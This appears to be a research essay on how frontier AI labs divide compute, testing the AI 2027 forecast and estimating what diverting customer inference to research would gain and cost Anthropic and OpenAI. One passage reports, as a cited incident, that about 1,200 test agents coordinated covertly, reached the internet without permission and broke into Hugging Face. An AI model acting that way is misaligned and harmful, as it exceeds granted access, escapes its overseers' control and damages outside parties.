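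Dean describes two large efforts for 2024, a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Together they use 650,000 chip-months, but the row's 40% share of OpenAI's fleet comes to 1.2 million over a year. Trial runs, failures and abandoned models would have to make up most of the difference.

OpenAI seems to use "training" just as broadly. The $3 billion it listed for training in 2024 was 44% of its compute spending, close to Dean's 40%. Its "research" category was 29% after Epoch AI's adjustment, compared with 25% for Dean's synthetic data, experiments and AI labor combined.

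Under the broad definition, which counts trial runs and unreleased models as experiments, experiments took around 37% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 rather than 4%. Part of the forecast's jump to 35% in late 2027 therefore comes from classifying more work as experiments. The combined share of training runs and experiments rises from 44% in 2024 to 46% in 2026 and 55% in late 2027, a much smaller increase than in the experiment row alone.

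### How the forecast has held up

Dean gives two conflicting spending series, one alongside the split and a higher one in a section on finances. The comparison below shows both series where they differ.

| | Dean's figure | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute spending, 2024 | $5.4 billion or $6 billion | OpenAI: $6.8 billion |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | OpenAI: $16.3 billion |
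| Compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion or $40 billion | OpenAI: about $50 billion planned; Anthropic: $18.8 billion in nine months |
| Customer share, 2024 | 33% | OpenAI: 26% to 32% |
| Customer share, 2025 | 30% | OpenAI: about half; Anthropic: about 40% |
| Customer share, 2026 | 28% | OpenAI: about a third planned; Anthropic: about 30% in the first half |
| Internal AI labor, 2025 | 3% | OpenAI: probably well under 1% |
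| Internal AI labor, 2026 | 4% | OpenAI: 0.5% to 4% by autumn |

The higher spending series was almost exactly right for 2025, but both series are too low for OpenAI in 2026. Dean's forecast of fleet size was more accurate than the lower spending series. Dean forecast 1 million H100e for 2025, and Epoch AI's year-end estimates imply that OpenAI had an average of 0.9 to 1.1 million that year. The lower series was too low for 2025 because each H100e cost OpenAI about $15,000 to $18,000 for the year, well above the $12,500 that the series implies.

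The forecast's clearest miss is the customer share of compute for 2025. Dean expected it to fall from 33% to 30%, but at OpenAI it rose to about half. OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion, below the $14 billion Dean had forecast, so unexpected revenue doesn't explain the rise. Dean underestimated the cost of serving customers. The forecast implies 27 to 34 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI spent about 67 cents. A lab with costs that high has to give customers far more of its compute than Dean assumed, or accept less revenue.

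The 2026 figure looks much more accurate. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses one frontier lab's 2026 accounts to estimate that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. That leaves at most 27% for customers, compared with Dean's 28%, and matches press accounts of Anthropic's filing. Anthropic is also similar in size to OpenBrain. If its fourth quarter only equals its third, it will spend about $29 billion on compute in 2026 and take in about $50 billion, compared with Dean's $30 billion and $45 billion.

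Gan's figure adds little to the press accounts because both probably draw on the same filing. The share of its compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers may also have risen since the first half of the year, and OpenAI's share is still only planned.

Dean's figures for internal AI labor were too high, at least if coding agents make up most of it. OpenAI researchers' use of agents has grown so fast that, even if agents took 4% of the company's compute in autumn 2026, they can hardly have taken more than a few tenths of a percent in late 2025, compared with Dean's 3%. For 2026 as a whole, 4% is probably also several times too high. But if nothing slows the growth, a lab could pass Dean's ceiling of 6% during 2027. A good test of Dean's reasoning would be whether OpenAI then holds the share down to protect its experiments.

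### Whether the authors have revised it

The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have published new compute shares. Its February 2026 review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged compute growth to be mostly on pace but didn't grade the split. It put overall progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's speed.

At 65% speed, however, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The review moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to account for an expected slowdown in the growth of training compute and human labor. The review predates METR's October finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the delay may be shorter. The late-2027 column is better read as a guess about a lab near the end of takeoff than as a prediction for a particular quarter.

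Other researchers have changed these numbers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reuses Dean's training shares but calls the final share of 20% an aggressive scenario for AI automation, and raises it to 30% in its baseline. Gan's model is calibrated to a more recent worked example from the AI Futures Project and starts with 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan holds these shares constant through an 18-month takeoff as a reference for comparing policies, not as a forecast of what a lab would choose.

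Dean has since worked on rules that would prevent the split in the forecast. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which Dean co-wrote in August 2026, discusses requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to inference for outside customers. The strictest version, a temporary pause, would require them to devote all of it to that.

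## How much customer inference could be diverted, and what research would gain

A lab like OpenAI at the end of 2025 could probably divert about three-quarters of its customer inference compute to research if it were willing to lose those customers' business. Its research compute would grow by about 75%, as much as ordinary growth would add in five months. The lab could run many times more AI workers, but research would speed up much less, because the workers need chips for experiments and would duplicate some of each other's work.

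The worked case is a fleet of 1.74 million H100e, half of which (870,000) serves customers.

### What a lab could take from its customers

A lab can't reassign the servers a cloud partner uses to run the lab's models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e probably already exclude Microsoft's servers, so subtracting them would deduct them twice. If the figure does include them, and they equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, only about 700,000 H100e of OpenAI's own chips serve customers. Anthropic's total includes partner-hosted inference, so a deduction is necessary there. This inference took roughly 10% of the company's compute in 2025, or about a quarter of its customer inference.

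Contracts with businesses are harder to allow for, because OpenAI doesn't publish their terms. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that developers' requests use a quarter as many tokens as ChatGPT does, or a fifth of the total. If OpenAI owes customers about that share of its service, it has to keep 174,000 H100e for them. The true amount could easily be half or twice that, since some developers buy without any commitment and some companies have long-term ChatGPT contracts.

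Other users have weaker claims to service. Free users, who took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, have no contract for a set amount of service. A lab could divert nearly half of its customer inference by cutting off free users alone. It can also reduce what subscribers get without ending their subscriptions, as Anthropic did with its peak-hour limits.

If the diverted compute runs AI workers, some of it has to go to monitoring them, a twentieth at the rate in Dean's forecast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

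| Step | H100e | Share of customer inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer inference | 870,000 | 100% |
| Partner-hosted inference | 0 (already left out) | 0% |
| Service owed under contract (assumed) | −174,000 | −20% |
| Monitoring the diverted compute | −33,000 | −4% |
| Available for research | 663,000 | 76% |

If contracts cover 10% of customer inference, the last figure becomes 86%, and if they cover 40%, it becomes 57%. Stricter monitoring could lower it much further. If a model as large as the workers checked every token, monitoring might take nearly as much compute as the work.

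A lab may be able to divert some compute to research without cutting service to customers. It needs enough chips for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. At DeepSeek, 18% of the serving nodes were free on average over a day. The same fraction at OpenAI would be about 157,000 H100e. But OpenAI's demand probably varies less, because its users live in more time zones, and it may already use some of its spare capacity for research.

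### Which chips suit which work

OpenAI mostly uses general-purpose Nvidia chips, which can both train and serve models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had about three older Hopper chips for every two newer Blackwells. Because Blackwells are much faster, they supplied about 63% of the combined H100e.

The main obstacle to training on the chips that serve customers is how they are connected. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so they all need to be on one fast network. Serving a model requires fast links only among the chips that hold a single copy of it, so a lab can spread the copies over many sites.

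| Use of the diverted chips | What it requires | Likely time to switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI workers, synthetic data, attempts in reinforcement learning | Almost the same setup as serving customers | Minutes to hours |
| Small experiments | One server or rack, plus training data and software | Hours to days |
| Large training runs | Tens of thousands of chips on one fast network | Weeks, and impossible at some sites |

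The times are rough guesses. DeepSeek's nightly switching suggests that hours are enough for small jobs, at least at a lab that has built the software for it. Security requirements could slow the change more than engineering work would. For example, a site that serves older models to the public might not meet the stricter rules OpenAI set for its Astra research.

H100e is also an imperfect guide to how many AI workers a chip can run, because it measures only arithmetic speed. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly load the model and the record of the task so far from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models the time for each stage of serving as either the arithmetic time or the loading time, whichever is longer. On long tasks, loading typically takes longer.

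Newer chips have improved more at running agents than at arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *All articles* measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt by replaying their recorded work. In the first results, from June 2026, Blackwell systems served far more agents per megawatt than Hopper systems. A lab would therefore probably do best to run AI workers on its Blackwells and small experiments on its Hoppers.

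Labs may be less able to switch future chips between uses. Dean expects the leading lab to run its AI researchers mostly on specialized inference chips by late 2027. If the chips that serve customers become that specialized too, a lab could still use them to run AI workers, but they would be of little use for training.

### How much research compute would grow

If customers use a share *s* of the fleet, research has the remaining 1 − *s*. Moving a fraction *d* of the customers' chips adds *ds* to research, so research compute grows by this factor:

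(1 − *s* + *ds*) ÷ (1 − *s*) = 1 + *ds* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If a lab splits its compute evenly between research and customer inference, moving half of the inference compute to research multiplies research compute by 1.5, and moving all of it doubles research compute. The gain is smaller at a lab that already gives research most of its chips.

| Customer share before the move | Half moved | Three-quarters moved | All moved |
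| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (OpenAI in 2025) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 33% (OpenAI's plan for 2026) | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| 27% (Anthropic in the first half of 2026) | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| 13% (AI 2027's leading lab in late 2027) | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.15 |

These gains are small compared with the growth of the fleets. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, or doubled every six months. Taking every chip from customers would give research the compute it would have had anyway six months later, and taking half would give it the compute it would have had about three and a half months later. The growth seems to be continuing. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests roughly another fourfold increase in H100e.

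A lab could also leave customers with the chips they have and give all the new ones to research. At fourfold growth a year, the fleet grows by 50% in three and a half months, which would be enough to double research compute. After a year, research would have 6.1 million H100e, compared with 3.5 million under a continued even split. The customers' share would fall to 12.5%, close to where AI 2027's leading lab ends up.

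Such a freeze wouldn't necessarily reduce service to customers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so the same chips could handle many more requests at today's quality. But some of that decline comes from better hardware, and customers would no longer receive it. They would also want newer models, which may take more compute to run.

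Withdrawing service from customers could free chips for AI workers within hours, while giving new chips to research takes months to add up. After two months, giving every new chip to research would have raised research compute by about 50%, no more than the lab could get immediately by moving half of customer inference. A lab could also do both.

Withdrawing chips from customers would also matter more if fleets grew more slowly. If fleets doubled each year, taking all the customers' chips would be worth a full year of growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explores a future in which each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds a year to the time needed for the next one. Labs could then keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the fleet, until there was no more compute to move from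 other uses.

### How many AI workers the chips could run

If all the diverted chips ran AI workers, internal AI labor would grow much faster than research compute as a whole. If it started at 4% of the fleet, the top of the range estimated for OpenAI in autumn 2026, moving half of customer inference would add another 25% of the fleet and increase internal AI labor about sevenfold. If it started at 1%, which is more likely, it would grow 26-fold.

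Analysts convert a lab's chips into an equivalent number of workers by dividing the tokens the lab can generate in a day by the tokens needed to do one person's daily work. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, was about 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion.

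The tokens in a workday are much harder to pin down.

| Basis for one workday | Tokens per workday | Tokens available per day | Resulting workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human thinking, at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 19 trillion | 80 million |
| GPT-5's use on METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 19 trillion | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Models' use on AI research tasks of up to eight hours | 500,000 | 10 trillion | 20 million |

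Epoch AI uses the first two rows to estimate 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The third row is a newer estimate by Chan and colleagues, who allow for a factor of ten in either direction. Half of OpenAI's customer inference at the end of 2025 was 435,000 H100e, which would support about 6 million workers at Epoch AI's ratio of workers to chips.

A different method gives numbers of the same order of magnitude. Epoch AI calculates that AI chips shipped through 2027 would have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A lab with a tenth of that memory could run 3 million to 17 million.

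All these estimates may be too high for the kind of agents that researchers use. OpenAI's figures for 2026 are consistent with roughly one to six H100e per running agent. At that rate, 435,000 H100e would run only 70,000 to 435,000 agents. An agent running around the clock works the equivalent of three eight-hour days, so these agents would equal 220,000 to 1.3 million workers. The gap between these numbers and the earlier estimates partly reflects speed, since an agent may finish in an hour what takes a person all day. Still, the lower numbers seem a safer guide to research, where agents work through long tasks on the most expensive models.

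The calculations also hold only if AIs can do the whole job. Epoch AI's estimate applies only to tasks that AI can already perform, and Chan and colleagues assume that future expert-level AIs will cost about as much to run as today's models. But even 220,000 capable AI workers would far outnumber the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI estimates work at all the frontier labs combined.

### Too many workers for the experiments

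With that many workers, the lab would run short of chips for their experiments. In the worked case, it has about 800,000 H100e for research other than AI labor, or fewer than four for each of 220,000 workers. With 6 million workers, about eight would share each H100e. By comparison, the leading lab in AI 2027 has roughly nine H100e of experiment compute per worker.

How much the shortage matters depends on whether labor can replace experiments. Careful thought might let a researcher run one expensive experiment instead of ten, or all ten might be necessary. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is well above 1, a lab can easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

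A simple calculation shows how the gain from diversion depends on σ. It leaves out human researchers and assumes that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. It also assumes that the lab starts with the best division of its research compute, with 8% for AI labor (4% of the whole fleet) and 92% for everything else. The lab then moves half of its customer inference compute to research.

| How easily labor replaces experiments | Research effort if AI workers get all the new chips | Research effort if the old proportions continue |
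| --- | --- | --- |
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 1.33 times | 1.5 times |
| In between (σ = 1) | 1.17 times | 1.5 times |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | No change | 1.5 times |

Even in the easy case, having seven times as many workers increases research effort by only a third. The lab does better by increasing both inputs in the old proportions, which multiplies effort by 1.5 whatever σ is. Research compute grows by the same factor, so the formula above gives an upper limit on the increase in effort under these assumptions.

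The weakest assumption is that the lab had already found the best division. Use of agents at OpenAI was doubling about every month in 2026, so the company clearly hadn't settled on a final share. Still, there is some reason to make the assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab gets its research at the lowest cost, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab adds 1% more of that input. A small share for AI labor would then mean that adding slightly more of it raises research effort only slightly.

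Suppose a new model makes every AI worker ten times as productive. If AI labor can easily replace experiments, the best share of research compute to give AI workers rises from 8% to 77%. If labor and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, that share falls below 1%, because a tenth as many chips running AI workers can now supply all the ideas that the experiment chips can test.

In the easy case, giving half of customer inference to these better workers would raise research effort 2.2-fold. But the lab could raise it 1.7-fold without diverting any customer inference, by moving its own chips from experiments to AI workers. Doing both, and dividing the larger total well between experiments and AI workers, would raise it 2.5-fold, so the customers' chips again add a factor of 1.5 over moving the lab's own chips alone. A lab at the start of a takeoff should therefore look first at how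 it divides the research compute it already has.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

The best-known attempt to measure σ for AI research produced two opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs can easily replace labor with compute, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee. The first version of the analysis estimates σ from this equation:

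ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, labs used about 2.6% more research compute per employee. Compute and labor therefore look like good substitutes.

The second version assumes that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as frontier models. It measures experiment compute by the number of frontier-sized training runs it could support. Frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values. If σ is near zero, research needs labor and experiments in nearly fixed proportions.

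The difference matters for takeoff because, in Whitfill and Wu's model, σ helps determine whether better software alone can keep speeding up AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the speedup can continue as long as extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, the chips limit research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

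The data don't support much confidence in either number. They include only 27 yearly observations, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources. Most seriously, the analysis has no separate data on research compute. It assumes that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024.

That assumption especially weakens the second estimate. It fixes the number of frontier experiments, which leaves no variation from which to learn how labs respond when experiments become more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The assumption also weakens the first estimate, which treats the growth of training runs as growth in research compute. Labs had many reasons to train larger models besides the falling price of chips.

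Later work treats the question as open. Whitfill and Wu both helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labor but leaves the division of compute between experiments and labor to future research.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at frontier scale, which favors fixed proportions. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI workers might find better ways to do so. They might also use approaches that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments at all.

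More efficient software alone would not let a lab run more frontier-sized experiments. If a discovery halves the compute needed for any training run, the lab can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But it will also use the savings to train a larger model for its next release, so a frontier-sized experiment will need as much compute as before. The lab could learn more about frontier models from the same compute only if small experiments became better at predicting full-scale results. If a test using a thousandth of the compute were as informative as a full-sized one, the lab could run a thousand such tests with the compute it now needs for one.

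Labs could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and comparing their progress, using AI labor instead of human labor to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The fixed-proportions case is probably more accurate for the first weeks after diversion, because a lab's methods are designed around the experiments it can run now, and developing methods that need fewer would take time. Substituting AI labor for experiments should become easier over the following months, particularly if some of the new AI workers study how to learn more from small tests.

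### Duplicated work and steps that have to wait

Even 1.5 times the research effort may not make research 1.5 times as fast, because two teams may independently discover the same training trick. Whitfill and Wu account for this duplication by raising research effort to a power λ of at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, 1.5 times the effort would speed up progress by 22% and twice the effort by 41%.

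The history of AI research doesn't clearly show such a penalty. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. But they warn that estimates from this period may attribute to researchers gains that came from rapidly growing compute. A lab diverting a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth in compute.

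Past data may also be a poor guide to the effects of a sudden jump in the number of workers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use at once. A factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. Standard growth models have no such limit, so they predict that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

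AI workers should be easier to coordinate than people because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies also share blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell proposes finding the point where extra workers stop helping by giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

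Diversion would matter more if faster research led to AIs that sped up research further. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this process could sustain itself without more chips or people only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising. The lift from diversion would fade as new ideas get harder to find if the gain stayed below the threshold, but would bring every later advance forward if the gain rose above it.

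Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly software progress could speed up after full automation. In their example, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, today's pace, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Starting with 1.5 times as much AI labor would shorten this to about 10 months, and starting with seven times as much would shorten it to about one month.

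The last figure is hard to believe because the model leaves out limits on compute and data. It also leaves out delays from steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a single frontier training run can now take three months or more. Additional AI workers could improve an existing model during such a run, but they could not use the run's results until it finished.

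## What diversion would cost in revenue and funding

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had enough money to cover its costs at their third-quarter level for almost two years without revenue. Its contracts for future compute would shorten that to roughly 16 months. A lab in Anthropic's position could therefore survive a takeoff of a few months without customers. Going without customers would threaten its later growth more than its survival, because lenders, chip suppliers and shareholders pay for a lab's next chips expecting that customers will eventually cover the cost.

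### How long Anthropic's cash would last

Anthropic's costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, against $17.0 billion of revenue. Diverting chips from customers would hardly change these costs, since Anthropic pays for a chip whether it serves a customer or runs an experiment. So nearly all the lost revenue would have to come out of the company's reserves.

Mowshowitz puts those reserves at $131 billion, which is correct for September 30. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on that date, for a total of $131.9 billion. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion also includes an unused credit line.

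The table shows how diversion would affect this money if costs stayed flat for a year. In the first case, revenue falls in proportion to the compute moved. In the second, Anthropic first takes compute from the customers who pay least for the compute they use.

| Customer compute moved | Quarterly loss, revenue falls in proportion | Cash after a year | Quarterly loss, least profitable use goes first | Cash after a year |
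| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.6 billion | $130 billion | $0.6 billion | $130 billion |
| A quarter | $4.8 billion | $113 billion | $2.3 billion | $123 billion |
| Half | $9.0 billion | $96 billion | $4.1 billion | $115 billion |
| All | $17.5 billion | $62 billion | $17.5 billion | $62 billion |

With no revenue, $131.9 billion would last a little under 23 months.

Anthropic doesn't publish its profit on each product, so the second case in the table is based on the assumption that subscribers and free users together use half of customer compute. That seems plausible, since subscribers pay a fixed fee however much of their allowance they use. Subscriptions brought in 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If subscribers and free users use only a quarter of customer compute, moving that quarter would cost 21% of revenue, only slightly less than in the proportional case.

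Anthropic's position is better than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the $17.5 billion of costs includes $2.0 billion of donation charges that used no cash. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that it also includes $1.1 billion of stock pay. Without these two items, costs were about $14.5 billion, and Anthropic's cash would last 27 months. Second, Anthropic couldn't lose all its revenue by moving its own chips away from customers, because it makes more than 40% of its sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If all of those sales run on servers that Anthropic can't redirect, it would keep about $6.8 billion of revenue a quarter, and its cash would last about three years at the full $17.5 billion of costs.

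The reserves have also grown since September. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of that may have gone to earlier investors, because Anthropic's filing allowed existing shareholders to sell in the same offering. If the company received all of it, its reserves would be about $213 billion, enough to cover three years if costs stayed flat.

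### The effect of $895.4 billion in commitments

Costs won't stay flat, however, because Anthropic has already agreed to buy far more compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks down the total:

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due through 2030, including those 12 months | $447.5 billion |
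| Due from 2031, nearly all by 2045 | About $448 billion |
| Agreements that Anthropic can end, or that start only if certain conditions are met | $213.8 billion |

The last row overlaps with the others. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without fixed dollar amounts.

Payments of $69.8 billion in a year come to about $17.5 billion a quarter, 77% more than Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. Its other cash costs were about $4.6 billion a quarter, or $18.5 billion a year. With no revenue, the first year would go as follows:

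$131.9 billion − $69.8 billion − $18.5 billion = $43.6 billion left

If the remaining payments through 2030 are spread evenly, they come to $116 billion a year. Adding other costs would bring Anthropic's spending to $11.2 billion a month, and the $43.6 billion would last less than four months, which brings the total to about 16 months. Keeping all of the November share sale would extend the total to about 23 months. The money would last longer if payments start lower and rise toward 2030, as they probably will, or if Anthropic ends some agreements.

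Even if Anthropic diverts no compute, it needs about twice its third-quarter revenue to break even while spending $116 billion a year on compute and $18.5 billion on everything else. In a passage of its filing that Kahn quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If it lost half of its revenue during those years, it would have about a quarter of what it needed.

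Some of the long-term contracts are *take-or-pay*, so Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the capacity unused. When demand is strong, diverting this capacity to research is costly because customers would have paid to use it. If customers needed less capacity than Anthropic had committed to buy, researchers could use the rest at almost no extra cost, but the company would already be losing money.

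### OpenAI's free users

OpenAI could divert much of its customer compute with little direct loss of revenue, because nearly half of that compute went to free users in 2025.

If free users still account for 45% of OpenAI's customer compute, diverting half of the total would mean ending free service and cutting paid service by about a tenth. On third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, that would cost about $0.9 billion a quarter, plus any lost advertising revenue. If revenue instead fell in proportion to customer compute, the loss would be $5 billion.

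OpenAI is less able than Anthropic to afford even a small loss of revenue. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, some of it probably non-cash, while Anthropic roughly broke even. OpenAI already depends on investors to cover its shortfall, before it diverts any compute.

Cutting off free users could also make those investors less willing to fund OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. Many future subscribers and most of the audience for advertisements come from the free service. Diverting its compute would reduce this quarter's revenue only slightly, but could substantially lower what investors expect OpenAI to earn later.

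### Who pays for the next chips

Labs seldom buy their largest blocks of compute with their own cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt is for chips and $15.2 billion is for data centers.

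A company created for this one deal borrows $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The company repays its lenders from Anthropic's lease payments. If Anthropic defaults, the chip supplier Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

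The interest rates give some idea of how lenders see the risk. The largest part of the debt, $24 billion with Broadcom's support, pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without that support pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of the difference, because the supported lenders also get repaid first.

If the $24 billion had also carried 8.5% interest, Anthropic would presumably have had to pay another $660 million a year, about 1% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. A lab could easily afford that. It would have a bigger problem if lenders declined to finance the next gigawatt at any ordinary rate, or if suppliers stopped guaranteeing the debt.

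The data centers are financed through a similar chain of promises. Project companies borrow to build five sites, the cloud company Fluidstack rents the sites and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Anthropic's customers are ultimately meant to provide the money for these payments.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its best evidence is that lenders committed much of this money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were willing to lend against growth that hadn't happened yet. They have since gone further. In October, four financial firms agreed to fund another company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults.

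This is good evidence about a lab whose sales everyone expects to rise, but lenders might treat a lab that deliberately cut its sales differently. They would have to believe that its research would produce something customers would later pay for, and that the lab would sell it in time to make its lease payments. A default would also be worse for a lab in the middle of a takeoff than for an ordinary company, because if Broadcom took over the lease or sold the racks, the lab would lose the chips it was using for research.

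Suppliers might be more patient than banks because many of them also own part of the lab. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs went to Microsoft, one of its investors. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its stake in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A supplier with that much at stake could let a lab pay late. But Amazon and Google also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, so they would have reason to object if Anthropic withdrew it.

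Shareholders are also betting on growth. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The shares opened 34% higher on their first day of trading, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

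Outside shareholders would have little power to stop a diversion they disliked. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, a separate trust can choose most of the directors, and Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh its public mission against shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders could still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and to keep staff whom it pays partly in stock.

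### Customers who might not return

Anthropic's customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can get out of its spending commitments. Many of their contracts let them reduce their use or stop with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted to buy $13.8 billion of future service, which is less than three months' revenue and about 1.5% of what Anthropic has committed to spend. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so revenue could fall noticeably if a few of them cut back or left.

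Customers can leave easily, partly because many companies already use both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Sacra, they move work between the two as new models come out. Sacra also cites a Forbes report that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing with it. A company that lost half its Claude capacity for a month could send the work elsewhere the same day.

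A short diversion can therefore reduce revenue long after it ends. If Anthropic cut half of its service for one quarter, losing $8.5 billion of revenue, and a third of the affected business never came back, it would continue to lose about $2.8 billion a quarter. Within nine months of service resuming, these further losses would add up to as much as the original loss, even if Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have stopped growing.

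The same ease of switching could help a lab recover. If companies follow the best model, a lab that emerged from takeoff with a clearly better one might win back most of its business within weeks. Customers who had built products on Claude and seen them fail would be harder to win back. They would reasonably want a second supplier, or a contract that guaranteed capacity and so limited the lab's freedom to divert compute again.

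### When one more chip should move

A lab should move compute from customers to research until the last chip moved is worth as much in research as it costs in lost profit and lost access to capital:

research value of one more chip = revenue it earned − serving costs avoided + harm to future sales and funding

The cost of diversion excludes the price of the chip because the lab pays it either way. Diverting compute from customers saves the lab mostly small expenses, such as payment fees and customer support, although a cloud partner's cut of sales can be large.

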